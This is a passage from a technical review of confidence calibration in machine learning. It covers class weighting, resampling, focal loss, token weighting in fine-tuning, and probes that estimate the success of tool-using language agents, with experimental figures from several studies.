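This is the same as subtracting ln w from the logit. On the trained network, the correction brought the confidences for all three weights close to the actual pneumonia rates, without any fitting on held-out data.

The evidence for this comes from plots with ten points per weight, and the paper does not give an ECE. Single deep networks tend to be overconfident, and Caplin and colleagues think that averaging 80 of them likely explains why the corrected confidences were calibrated. If a developer has only one network, its logits may be both shifted and inflated. Platt scaling can correct both problems, but subtracting ln w corrects only the shift.

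### When the shift is not ln w

Much larger weights can break the inversion. Goto (2026), in *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, studied weights of up to 8 million in systems that recommend products. One dataset came from the bank Santander, and the task was to predict which of 24 products each customer would add in the next month. Goto trained two sets of classifiers, with a separate classifier for each product, using gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. One set was trained without weights, and the other weighted each product's buyers by the ratio of non-buyers to buyers, as the XGBoost library's documentation suggests.

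Goto measured the quality of each customer's top seven recommendations with MAP@7, a score where 1 is perfect. Weighting reduced the score from 0.808 to 0.117.

Some of this loss follows from the formula. Each product had its own weight, so the logits shifted by different amounts and their order could change. A single weight shared by all products would have shifted every logit equally and kept the order. An agent with a separate success predictor for each tool could have the same problem. A tool with a 10% chance of success and a weight of 9 would get a confidence of 50% and rank above an unweighted tool with a 30% chance.

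Goto measured this effect alone by adding ln w to the logits of the unweighted classifiers. The score fell only to 0.646, which accounts for 23% of the loss. Goto attributes the rest to "odds-shift slippage", the gap between the shift a weight should produce and the shift training produces.

For five of the 24 products, the median shift was 0.98 times ln w, almost exactly what the theory predicts. Goto could not measure the shift for the other 19 because some of their confidences had reached exactly 1. Large weights cause this. Suppose one branch of a decision tree ends with 1 buyer and 1,000 non-buyers, and another ends with 10 buyers and 990 non-buyers. With a weight of 1 million, their purchase rates of 0.1% and 1% become 99.9% and 99.99%. With enough trees and a large enough weight, the computer rounds such values to 1. The logit of 1 is infinite, so subtracting ln w has no effect, and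 the original order of the tied cases is lost.

On a second dataset, of grocery orders from Instacart, the median shift was 0.88 times ln w for boosted trees and 1.06 times ln w for a neural network, again counting only products with no confidences of exactly 1. Another estimate, covering more products, gave 0.78 for the boosted trees on Santander and 0.50 on Instacart. So ln w is a reasonable first guess for the shift, but a developer should check it against held-out outcomes.

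The table shows how well several corrections repaired the Santander recommendations.

| Classifiers | Correction | MAP@7 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted | none | 0.117 |
| Weighted | subtract ln w | 0.151 |
| Weighted | subtract a fitted constant for each product | 0.738 |
| Weighted | isotonic regression for each product | 0.784 |
| Unweighted | none | 0.808 |
| Unweighted | isotonic regression for each product | 0.819 |

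The fitted constant recovered 90% of the loss, so most of the loss still came from a constant shift for each product, though not one of ln w. Fitting such a constant is Platt scaling with the slope a fixed at 1. The 90% figure is based on ranking scores, so it does not show how well calibrated the corrected probabilities were.

Three products had no buyers in the data used for calibration, so isotonic regression had nothing to fit. Goto replaced their confidences with their average purchase rates from the training data. Leaving their confidences inflated reduced the score from 0.784 to 0.465, because uncorrected products can outrank all the corrected ones. A developer who calibrates each tool separately would need a similar rule for a new tool with no recorded successes.

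Goto also limited how far each tree could move a logit, which prevented any confidence from reaching 1. With the loosest limit, subtracting ln w raised the score from 0.718 to 0.806, almost matching the unweighted classifiers. With the tightest limit, the shift could be at most 0.9, while ln w was as high as 15.9, so subtracting ln w overcorrected badly. In these experiments, subtracting ln w helped only when training had produced most of the intended shift and almost no confidences had reached 1.

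### Copied and synthetic successes

Oversampling adds cases of the rare class to the training data. In theory, copying real cases is equivalent to weighting them. SMOTE, a common alternative, creates synthetic cases by interpolating between similar real ones.

Suppose some tasks with two tool calls and some with six succeed, but every task with four calls fails. A class weight leaves the best confidence for the four-call tasks at 0%, because nine times zero successes is zero. SMOTE could create synthetic successes with four calls and raise that confidence. The shift would then differ between kinds of task, so subtracting a single constant could not undo it.

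Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, compared these methods on five public datasets in which the ratio of the common class to the rare one ranged from 1.9:1 to 70:1. The table gives averages over two tree models, random forests and gradient boosting.

| Training method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| Copied rare cases | 0.064 | 0.863 |
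| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Discarded common cases | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 |

Class weights barely changed ECE in Liu's random forests, which seems to conflict with the pneumonia results. The type of model probably explains much of the difference. Liu's trees could keep splitting the data until each branch ended in cases of only one class. A branch with only successes gives 100% and a branch with only failures gives 0%, whatever the weight, so weighting has little effect. Liu recommends class weights to developers who need calibrated probabilities. That advice fits these tree models but would be bad for the logistic regression in Probabl's tutorial or for the pneumonia detector.

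Discarding common cases harmed calibration the most. On the dataset with a ratio of 70 to 1, ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set of about 50 cases, because another balanced sample of the same size gave an ECE of 0.397. But both samples were balanced, with the same artificial success rate, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a small training set from the effect of balancing it.

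Liu also tried an analytic correction on the gradient-boosting models trained with SMOTE. It is equivalent to subtracting ln w, where w is calculated from the real and artificial shares of rare cases. ECE was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after, a difference that was not statistically significant. Isotonic regression reduced ECE to 0.026, but AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.835. Part of that fall may come from training on less data, because Liu set aside 30% of the training cases to fit the calibration.

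Liu suggests that the analytic correction failed because SMOTE changes what the rare cases look like as well as how common they are. This is plausible, but the gradient-boosting models already had an ECE of 0.082 without resampling. SMOTE can account for only a small part of the 0.090, and the rest probably reflects the overconfidence typical of boosting. Subtracting a constant would not have removed that overconfidence even if SMOTE had produced a uniform shift.

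### When weighting is still reasonable

One class weight does little harm if a developer only needs to rank calls with a single classifier, because adding the same constant to every logit preserves their order. Weighting can still change what the classifier learns. Average AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.861 in Liu's experiments, but in Goto's Santander experiment the average AUROC within each product fell from 0.824 to 0.793.

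Weights can also help when successes are so rare that ordinary training fails. Goto's unweighted neural network on Instacart had an AUROC of 0.424 within products, which is worse than chance, and its MAP@7 was 0.056, the same as for a list of the most popular products. The weighted network had an AUROC of 0.836, but weighting shifted its probabilities by different amounts for different products, which reduced its MAP@7 to 0.008. Isotonic regression then raised the MAP@7 to 0.081, so weighting followed by calibration gave better recommendations than no weighting.

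Weighting is also common when one kind of error is worse than the other. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a weight of 99 on pneumonia cases with a cut-off of 50% should lead to the same decisions as no weight with a cut-off of 1%. The choice then depends on whether training with or without the weight produces the better network.

In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) trained a later version of the pneumonia detector with several class weights. For each weighted loss they tested, they could get a lower value by training with a smaller weight on pneumonia and adjusting the confidences afterwards.

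Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared weighted training with unweighted training followed by the same adjustment. They judged both by the weighted loss, which should favour weighted training. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia, the average loss over five runs was 0.805 for weighted training and 0.749 for unweighted training. Unweighted training also had the lower average loss in all their other tests on X-rays and photographs, though the difference was sometimes small. For infiltration, a lung abnormality, the loss was 0.214 with weighted training and 0.211 with unweighted training.

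Autor and colleagues argue that heavy weighting reduces the benefit of learning to distinguish cases. At a weight of 99, a 10% chance of pneumonia becomes 92% and a 50% chance becomes 99%. Giving both patients a high confidence adds little to the loss, so training does little to teach the network to tell them apart.

A class weight also builds into the classifier a single assumption about how much worse one kind of error is than the other. That may suit a detector for one disease, but not an agent whose errors do more harm with some tools than with others. With an unweighted classifier, a developer can change any tool's threshold without retraining.

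## Focal loss: weighting examples by difficulty

Class weighting gives every success the same weight. Focal loss weights each training example separately, with less weight when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct label. Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for object detection, where most of the image regions a detector examines are background and easy to classify.

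If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the focal loss is

−(1 − p)^γ ln p

The developer chooses γ, and Lin's team suggested 2. At γ = 0 the formula is the ordinary log loss. At γ = 2, it multiplies the log loss by 0.25 for an example with p = 0.5 and by 0.01 for one with p = 0.9. The harder example's log loss is 6.6 times the easier one's, while its focal loss is 164 times as large.

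These factors exaggerate how little an easy example matters. Training responds to the slope of the loss, and the factor itself changes with p. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, derived the ratio of the focal loss's slope to the log loss's:

(1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ − 1) ln p

At γ = 2, the ratio of the focal loss gradient to the cross-entropy gradient is 0.60 when the model assigns the correct class a probability of p = 0.5, and 0.03 when p = 0.9. At p = 0.1 the ratio is 1.22, so very hard examples produce larger gradients than they would under cross-entropy.

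### Proper and improper losses

A loss is proper if reporting the true probability gives the lowest average loss. The log loss and the Brier score are proper. A class weight shifts the log-odds because it makes the log loss improper. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that focal loss is improper for every γ above 0.

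Take a group of similar tool calls, 90% of which succeed. If a predictor gives them all a confidence of q, the average focal loss at γ = 2 is

−0.9 (1 − q)² ln q − 0.1 q² ln(1 − q)

| Reported confidence | Average log loss | Average focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.173 |
| 69% | 0.451 | 0.088 |
| 80% | 0.362 | 0.111 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.187 |
| 95% | 0.346 | 0.270 |

Log loss is lowest at the correct confidence of 90%, but focal loss is lowest at 69.4%. Even a confidence of 50% has a lower focal loss than 90%. At q = 0.9, focal loss multiplies the log loss of each successful call by 0.01 and that of each failed call by 0.81. Failures therefore account for most of the loss, although they are only a tenth of the calls, and lowering q reduces the total.

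With two outcomes, the distortion is symmetrical around 50%. A true rate of 10% becomes 31%, and 50% doesn't change. Focal loss therefore pulls confidences towards 50% from both sides, much as a temperature above 1 does, whereas a class weight moves them all in one direction. A model that minimises focal loss still gives its highest probability to the most likely class, so it can still make the right choices. Charoenphakdee's team also gave a formula that recovers the true probabilities from the distorted ones.

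With many classes, focal loss can instead make a model overconfident. For example, a model might give one tool a probability of 10% and each of 90 others 1%. If these values minimise the focal loss at γ = 2, the recovery formula gives the top tool a true probability of 8.9%, so the model is slightly overconfident. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that this can't happen when the top confidence is above 50%.

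### Experiments with deep networks

Mukhoti and colleagues found that focal loss usually improved calibration, even though it is an improper loss. They trained networks with the log loss and with focal loss, then fitted a temperature to each. The table shows some of their results for γ = 3, as ECE in percent with the fitted T in brackets.

| Network and dataset | Log loss | Log loss, scaled | Focal loss | Focal loss, scaled |
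|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.52 | 3.42 (2.1) | 5.13 | 1.97 (1.1) |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 19.05 | 4.43 (2.3) | 8.64 | 3.95 (1.2) |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.35 | 1.35 (2.5) | 1.48 | 1.42 (1.1) |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 15.32 | 5.48 (1.4) | 1.87 | 1.87 (1.0) |
| Convolutional network, 20 Newsgroups | 17.92 | 2.39 (3.4) | 8.67 | 3.51 (1.5) |
| Tree-LSTM, film reviews | 7.37 | 2.62 (1.8) | 16.05 | 1.78 (0.5) |

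Before temperature scaling, focal loss had the lower ECE in 10 of the 11 combinations tested. After scaling, it had the lower ECE in 8, sometimes by very little. Error rates changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, except on 20 Newsgroups, where the error rate rose from 26.7% to 29.3%.

The film reviews are the exception before scaling. Focal loss more than doubled the ECE of the network, which only had to classify each review as positive or negative. The fitted temperature of 0.5 shows that the network had become underconfident.

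Mukhoti et al. attributed the usual improvement to the slope of the focal loss, which is almost zero for confident examples. This slows the growth in confidence that the log loss encourages late in training. They warned that with a γ of 7 or more, the slope would vanish too early and training would fail, but later experiments with γ = 7, described below, went reasonably well.

Focal loss may also improve discrimination, because it changes what the network learns. The same researchers tested whether the spread of predictions from networks trained on CIFAR-10 could separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. Focal loss raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.97 for a ResNet-110, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 for a wider network, so most of the apparent benefit comes from one network that did badly with log loss. Applying temperature scaling to the ResNet-110 trained with log loss lowered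 its AUROC slightly, to 0.60.

### Why underconfidence in training can help

*Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) explains how an improper loss can produce better calibration. It proves that focal loss is a proper loss applied to a transformed confidence. For two classes at γ = 2, the transformation raises a confidence of 69% to 90%, and one of 90% to 99.7%. Training with focal loss is therefore equivalent to adding this transformation as a final layer, training with the proper loss, and removing the layer before use.

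With the layer, the confidences should match the success rates in the training data. Without it, they are too low, but this partly offsets the overconfidence that networks tend to show on new data.

For two classes, the transformation is almost the same as temperature scaling with T below 1. In the example above, the logit of 69.4% is 0.82 and the logit of 90% is 2.20, so T is 0.82 / 2.20, or 0.37. For other values of γ, Komisarenko and Kull fitted the line 1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85, which gives a T of 0.36 here. They report that the best-matching temperature reproduces the transformation to within 0.1 percentage points.

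This link gives a rough prediction of the temperature a network will need. They estimate that a network trained with the log loss needs a T of 2 to 2.5 on new data, and that the transformation acts like a T of 0.4 to 0.5 for the usual values of γ. A network trained with focal loss needs both, and their product is about 1. The fitted temperatures for the focal-loss image networks in the table are close to this, between 1.0 and 1.2.

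The same arithmetic fits the film reviews, though Komisarenko and Kull did not apply it to them. With two classes and γ = 3, their line gives a T of 0.27. The log-loss network was only mildly overconfident, needing a T of 1.8, so focal loss overcorrected it. Multiplying 0.27 by 1.8 gives 0.49, close to the T of 0.5 fitted for the focal-loss network.

The effect seems to weaken as the number of classes grows. In the table, the ratio of the focal-loss temperature to the log-loss temperature is 0.28 for the two-class reviews, 0.44 for CIFAR-10 (ten classes), and 0.71 for Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). A predictor of whether a tool call will succeed has two classes, so it could easily become underconfident with a γ of 3, even if that value suits an image classifier.

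Combining remedies can also overcorrect a model's confidence. *A Comparative Study of Confidence Calibration in Deep Learning* (2022) tested focal loss on CIFAR-10 alongside mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images. Each reduced overconfidence on its own, but together they made the network underconfident and worsened its calibration. Temperature scaling improved calibration in all four training settings.

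Komisarenko and Kull's explanation assumes that the network sees groups of similar examples with mixed outcomes. But a network that can memorise its training data can treat each example as its own group, with a success rate of 0% or 100%. As Mukhoti and colleagues point out, focal loss then has its minimum at the same extreme probabilities as the log loss. Such a network would be underconfident on its training data only because training ends before it reaches those extremes. The explanation based on slopes covers this case. The imaginary final layer turns a confidence of 90% into 99.7%, so raising the confidence further reduces the proper loss very little.

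### Combining focal loss with a temperature

For a two-class predictor, the distortion from focal loss is close to the effect of a temperature that the developer chooses before training. Fitting T afterwards corrects for it, so any remaining benefit must come from what the network learned, such as a better ranking.

The two corrections are less interchangeable with more classes. Even with three classes, the best-matching temperature can differ from the transformation by up to 8 percentage points when γ is large. Komisarenko and Kull trained ResNet-50 networks with several losses and fitted a temperature to each network. The table gives the resulting ECE in percent, averaged over five runs.

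| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1.03 | 3.01 | 5.57 |
| Focal loss, γ = 1 | 1.05 | 1.66 | 3.27 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 1.48 | 1.28 | 2.21 |
| Focal loss, γ = 7 | 0.66 | 1.83 | 1.01 |

On the two harder datasets, combining focal loss with temperature scaling clearly improved calibration more than temperature scaling alone. On CIFAR-10, only γ = 7 did so, and reducing accuracy from 95.0% to 93.1% does not seem worthwhile for a 0.37-point improvement in ECE.

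Komisarenko and Kull also applied the transformation as a correction after training, fitting its γ together with T. This "focal temperature scaling" gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling alone in all 18 comparisons. For the log-loss network on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 3.01% to 2.13%. The best γ there was −0.5, which lowers confidence instead of raising it, so the improvement comes from the second adjustable parameter, not from imitating focal loss. NLL hardly changed. With only two classes, the method would gain almost nothing over temperature scaling because the transformation and the temperature would have nearly the same effect.

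### Weighting tokens in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on example responses. The usual loss adds up −ln p over the tokens of each response, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. Several recent methods apply focal loss's idea to individual tokens by multiplying each term by a weight.

Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, argue that p alone is a poor guide to a token's importance. In "The answer is essentially 5", a model may give "essentially" a low probability because "basically" would do just as well. A low probability for "5" is more likely to be a mistake. Their method, RankTuner, therefore also uses entropy, H, which measures in bits how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. It multiplies a starting weight by

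(p × s)^(−K)

When H is at least 2 bits, s is 2^H / 4 + 1. Otherwise s is 2 minus the probability of the model's top token. K is 1 / (log₂(ξ + 1))², where ξ is the larger of s and the rank of the correct token among the model's predictions. When the model is very uncertain, K is close to 0 and the multiplier is close to 1.

The starting weight is 1 for general tasks and p for mathematics. These are the resulting weights for three invented tokens:

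| Situation | p | Weight, general tasks | Weight, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is 90% sure of the correct token | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| The model is 90% sure of a wrong token and ranks the correct one second | 0.05 | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| The correct token is one of 20 equally likely words | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.05 |

Focal loss at γ = 2 would give both of the 5% tokens a factor of 0.90. On general tasks, RankTuner also favours hard tokens, but it gives replaceable words little of this extra weight. In mathematics it favours easy tokens instead, and the easy token counts almost six times as much as the confident mistake. Yu's team justify this by arguing that the models already know most of the mathematics, so a low-probability token is more likely to be noise.

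Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B solved 65.1% of the 500 problems in one test before fine-tuning, 54.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 72.4% after RankTuner. These figures measure task accuracy, and the paper reports no ECE, Brier score or other comparison of confidence with correctness. "Calibration" in its title refers to adjusting the weights for entropy. Yu and colleagues did measure the entropy of the fine-tuned models' outputs, which shows how sure a model is but not how often it is right. RankTuner kept this entropy closest to the original model's.

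There is some reason to expect the mathematics weights to harm calibration. A rival method, dynamic fine-tuning, weights each token by p alone, which is equivalent to using −p as the loss. If one token is correct 70% of the time and another 30%, and the model gives the first a probability of q, the average loss is

−0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = −0.3 − 0.4q

This is lowest at q = 1, so the loss pushes the model toward complete confidence in a token that is right 70% of the time. Focal loss would push that confidence below 70%. In the entropy measurements, dynamic fine-tuning narrowed the model's predictions more than any other method did. RankTuner's mathematics weights push in the same direction, though less strongly, so a model trained with them may well need a temperature above 1 afterwards.

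## ProbeCal: both corrections tested on tool-using agents

*Uncertainty Calibration for Tool-Using Language Agents* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) tested example reweighting and temperature scaling on language models that solve problems by writing programs. Its probe, ProbeCal, estimates how likely a prompt or an execution trace is to succeed. The probe made the agents much more accurate on questions about tables and slightly more accurate on competition mathematics. Reweighting and temperature scaling, which were optional additions to the probe, changed very little.

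### Agents that write programs

The agents came from an earlier system, *TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024), in which a language model answers questions by writing short Python programs, with Python functions as its tools. To find a rate of change in a table, for example, the model can write out every lookup, subtraction and division, or it can define a function that does all of this and call it.

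Liu and colleagues tested two settings. With a fixed toolset, the agent has two possible prompts: write a program from basic functions, or first write helper functions for the current question. The agent does not keep these helpers for later questions. With a self-built toolset, the agent keeps useful functions and has three possible prompts: use a function from the toolbox, create a new one, or ignore the toolbox.

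The questions came from MATH, a collection of competition problems in seven subjects, and TabMWP, a set of word problems about tables. Liu and colleagues treated each MATH subject as a separate dataset, which makes eight datasets with TabMWP. The probe had between 198 and 1,065 training questions per dataset.

The main model was CodeLlama-7B, which Meta released in August 2023. It was weak at these tasks. With the self-built toolset and a single program per question, it correctly answered 21% of the TabMWP questions and 15% of the algebra questions.

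A weak model can still do fairly well if it makes several attempts and a selector picks out the good ones. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) had a CodeLlama model write 15 programs for each question. The most common answer was right 25% of the time, but at least one of the 15 programs was right 44% of the time, so a perfect selector would have added 19 percentage points. An agent without TroVE's toolbox scored 24% with the same number of attempts, so the toolbox added about one point.

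### The probe and its two corrections

ProbeCal uses a three-layer network to estimate the probability of success. The network's input is an embedding, the list of numbers that CodeLlama computes internally for a piece of text. Its training examples are prompts and traces from questions with known answers.

Liu and colleagues trained the network for two of the tool-use decisions described earlier. The prompt version estimates the chance of success before the model writes anything, and the agent favours prompts with higher estimates. The trace version scores each finished program, and the agent uses the scores to choose among the programs' answers.

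The weighting option multiplies the training loss on each success by the ratio of failures to successes. On TabMWP with the self-built toolset, 23% of the training traces succeeded, so this ratio is about 3.3 over the whole training set. For the temperature option, Liu and colleagues fitted T on a tenth of the training data.

ProbeCal also tests giving the network CodeLlama's token probabilities as an extra input, summarised in two ways called SORT and E.S.L. Both summaries also serve as baselines.

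### Weighing votes by confidence

Agents usually choose between several traces by self-consistency, which means taking the most common answer. ProbeCal replaces this with a confidence-weighted vote, in which each trace adds its confidence to the total for its answer and the agent takes the answer with the highest total.

Suppose a model produces three traces for the same question. One ends in the answer 12 with 95% confidence, and the other two end in 15 with 45% confidence each. A plain vote picks 15 by two to one, but the weighted vote picks 12 because its weight of 0.95 exceeds the combined 0.90 for 15.

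Liu and colleagues expected temperature scaling to have little effect on accuracy, since it only multiplies every logit by the same constant. It does leave the ranking of individual traces unchanged, but it can change the winner of a summed vote. Take logits of 3 for the first trace and −0.2 for each of the others:

| Temperature | Confidence of the trace for 12 | Total for the two traces for 15 | Winner |
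|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 2 × 0.450 = 0.900 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 2 × 0.483 = 0.967 | 15 |

At high temperatures, the traces' votes have nearly equal weight, so the result approaches a plain majority vote. At temperatures close to 0, the agent counts only the traces whose original confidence was above 50%. If the agent summed logits instead of probabilities, T would never change the winner, because it would divide every total by the same number.

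Later voting methods use this effect deliberately. *CISC*, the method in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), divides each confidence score by T, applies the softmax function across all the traces for a question, and then sums the shares for each answer. As T grows, this too approaches a plain majority vote. If one trace scores 0.95 and two traces that agree on a different answer score 0.45 each, the single trace wins when T is below about 0.72 and loses when T is higher. *VecCISC* (2026) uses the same formula, but takes its scores from a second language model that criticises each answer, and finds T by trying a range of values.

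This T is different from the calibration and sampling temperatures. It sets how much confidence counts relative to the number of votes, so the value that gives the most accurate vote may not give calibrated probabilities.

### What the probe added

The table shows accuracy on TabMWP with the self-built toolset, in percent, for different numbers of traces per question.

| Method | 1 trace | 5 traces | 20 traces |
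|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, prompts chosen equally often | 21.3 | 36.7 | 45.6 |
| Plain vote, prompts chosen by past success | 23.2 | 38.5 | 46.8 |
| ProbeCal for prompts | 28.5 | 42.2 | 48.9 |
| ProbeCal for traces | 21.3 | 41.5 | 53.4 |
| ProbeCal for both | 28.5 | 45.9 | 54.3 |

Choosing prompts helps most when the agent has only one attempt. Some of that gain comes from knowing which prompt works best in general, but most of it requires a separate estimate for each question. Scoring traces can't help when there is only one to choose from, and it matters more as the number of traces grows. With both versions of the probe, five traces gave slightly better accuracy than a plain vote over 20.

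The gains on mathematics were much smaller. The next table gives accuracy in percent, followed by ECE. The results use 10 traces with the fixed toolset and 20 with the self-built one.

| Method | TabMWP, fixed | TabMWP, self-built | Algebra, fixed | Algebra, self-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 51.8 / 0.690 | 45.6 / 0.788 | 29.0 / 0.823 | 34.1 / 0.851 |
| Vote weighted by SORT | 52.0 / 0.305 | 45.9 / 0.387 | 29.1 / 0.407 | 33.9 / 0.396 |
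| Vote weighted by E.S.L. | 52.6 / 0.163 | 44.1 / 0.148 | 28.2 / 0.048 | 32.8 / 0.096 |
| ProbeCal for prompts | 53.9 / 0.067 | 48.9 / 0.078 | 29.9 / 0.052 | 34.4 / 0.054 |
| ProbeCal for traces | 56.4 / 0.057 | 53.4 / 0.072 | 30.7 / 0.047 | 35.2 / 0.051 |
| ProbeCal for both | 57.3 / 0.035 | 54.3 / 0.043 | 31.2 / 0.026 | 35.5 / 0.027 |

Across all 3,201 MATH test questions, ProbeCal for both raised accuracy from 26.3% to 27.6% with the fixed toolset and from 27.1% to 28.2% with the self-built one. These gains are small compared with the 19 points that Sesterhenn and colleagues found a perfect selector could add. In three of the 16 combinations of dataset and toolset, ProbeCal for both did slightly worse than a plain vote.

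### Which baseline is fair

A plain vote has no confidences to calibrate, and its ECE of 0.690 to 0.851 is what a predictor gets by assigning 100% confidence to every trace. On TabMWP with the self-built toolset, 21.2% of the traces succeed, so constant certainty gives an ECE of 1 − 0.212 = 0.788. The fall from 0.788 to 0.043 therefore mostly reflects how often CodeLlama fails.

The token probabilities are a fairer comparison because a developer could use them as confidences. On the same task, their ECE was 0.387 with SORT and 0.148 with E.S.L. ProbeCal for both had a lower ECE, at 0.043. Its ECE was below that of E.S.L. in 15 of the 16 combinations and equal to it in the other. The trace version alone had a higher ECE than E.S.L. in six of the 16.

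An even simpler baseline, which assigns every trace the success rate from the training data, does better than ProbeCal on this measure. For TabMWP with the self-built toolset, the success rate is 23.2% in training and 21.2% in testing, so the baseline's ECE is 0.020, less than half of ProbeCal's 0.043. The same calculation on the other published figures gives the baseline a lower ECE than ProbeCal in 14 of the 16 combinations.

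If confidence were constant, the weighted vote would be the same as a plain one, so the extra accuracy on TabMWP shows that ProbeCal can separate good traces from bad ones. Its low ECE alone is not evidence of this, and Liu and colleagues' tables contain no AUROC or Brier score.

E.S.L.'s low ECE did not lead to more accurate votes. On algebra with the fixed toolset, E.S.L. and ProbeCal for traces had nearly the same ECE (0.048 and 0.047). Weighting votes by E.S.L. lowered accuracy from 29.0% to 28.2%, while weighting them by ProbeCal raised it to 30.7%.

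### Other models and smaller training sets

Liu and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with other models. Llama-3-8B, from April 2024, answered 75.2% of the TabMWP questions correctly with a plain vote over 10 traces and 78.5% with ProbeCal for both. Mistral-7B's accuracy (the model is from September 2023) rose from 61.1% to 66.6% on TabMWP with 20 traces and the self-built toolset, but fell from 30.0% to 29.9% on the counting and probability problems in MATH.

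ProbeCal varied the amount of training data with the larger CodeLlama-13B, on TabMWP with the fixed toolset. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in percent for 10 traces, followed by ECE. A plain vote reached 65.7% accuracy.

| Training questions | ProbeCal for prompts | ProbeCal for traces | ProbeCal for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.2 / 0.117 | 67.7 / 0.076 | 67.1 / 0.064 |
| 100 | 67.6 / 0.088 | 68.5 / 0.071 | 69.1 / 0.042 |
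| 200 | 68.1 / 0.084 | 69.6 / 0.055 | 70.3 / 0.038 |
| 500 | 68.1 / 0.077 | 70.5 / 0.034 | 71.1 / 0.034 |

With 50 training questions, the trace version gave a little over 40% of the improvement it gave with 500. Asking CodeLlama-13B to state its own confidence required no training questions, but resulted in an ECE of 0.212 and reduced accuracy to 64.7%.

The only closed model Liu and colleagues report on is OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024. It answered 75.8% of the counting and probability problems correctly. Its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.118 with SORT and 0.515 with E.S.L. They take these values as evidence that language models are still poorly calibrated when using tools.

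E.S.L. must have given many of GPT-4o-mini's correct answers far too little confidence to produce an ECE of 0.515. If three quarters of the model's traces succeed, complete confidence in every answer would give an ECE of only about 0.24, so overconfidence can't be the main cause. With CodeLlama-7B and the fixed toolset on the same subject, E.S.L. had a lower ECE than SORT, at 0.095 against 0.470. This may be because E.S.L. produces low values in general, which suit a model that mostly fails, but the published figures don't settle this. The GPT-4o-mini result therefore depends on how token probabilities are summarised as well as on the model.

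All these models were old by autumn 2026, but newer evidence also favours probes. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-8B to predict whether its answers to mathematics problems were right. Compared with confidence taken from the model's output, the probe raised AUROC from 0.752 to 0.894 and lowered ECE from 0.270 to 0.083. These were ordinary reasoning problems, so the result is only weak evidence about tool use.

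### What weighting and temperature added

Liu and colleagues trained the probe with and without class weights, and measured each version before and after temperature scaling. The probes that did not take token probabilities as an extra input give 16 comparisons for prompts and 16 for traces. The table shows how often each correction lowered the ECE on test questions, left it unchanged or raised it, with the average change in brackets.

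| Correction | Prompts: lower / same / higher | Traces: lower / same / higher |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting, added to the plain probe | 15 / 0 / 1 (−0.0035) | 16 / 0 / 0 (−0.0045) |
| Temperature, added to the plain probe | 16 / 0 / 0 (−0.0063) | 1 / 1 / 14 (+0.0031) |
| Temperature, added to the weighted probe | 11 / 4 / 1 (−0.0029) | 0 / 0 / 16 (+0.0083) |

Example reweighting was the more reliable correction. It lowered ECE in 31 of 32 comparisons, but always by less than 0.01. Temperature scaling improved calibration for every prompt probe but worsened it for nearly every trace probe.

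The benefits of the two corrections did not add up. Temperature scaling made every weighted trace probe worse. In the worst case, on the MATH prealgebra problems with the fixed toolset, weighting lowered the ECE from 0.088 to 0.081 and temperature scaling then raised it to 0.111. Trace probes with both corrections had a higher ECE than probes with neither in 12 of the 16 combinations. For prompts, using both was always better than using neither, but hardly better than temperature scaling alone.

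Accuracy changed even less. On TabMWP with the self-built toolset, the trace version scored 53.40% without corrections, 53.50% with a temperature and 53.72% with weights. The 0.32-point gain from weighting was the largest in any of the 16 combinations, yet it amounts to fewer than two of the 500 test questions. Weighting raised accuracy in 15 of the 16, so the effect may be real, but a developer would hardly notice it. Temperature scaling never changed the trace version's accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In principle it could have changed many votes, as the example with three traces shows, but evidently few were close enough to change.

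Averaging the prompt and trace outputs improved calibration more than four times as much as weighting did. Liu and colleagues used this average to calculate ECE for ProbeCal for both, and it had a lower ECE than the trace output in all 16 combinations, by a mean of 0.020. Averaging probably helps here, as it did with the 80 pneumonia networks, because two predictors that make partly different mistakes are less overconfident together.

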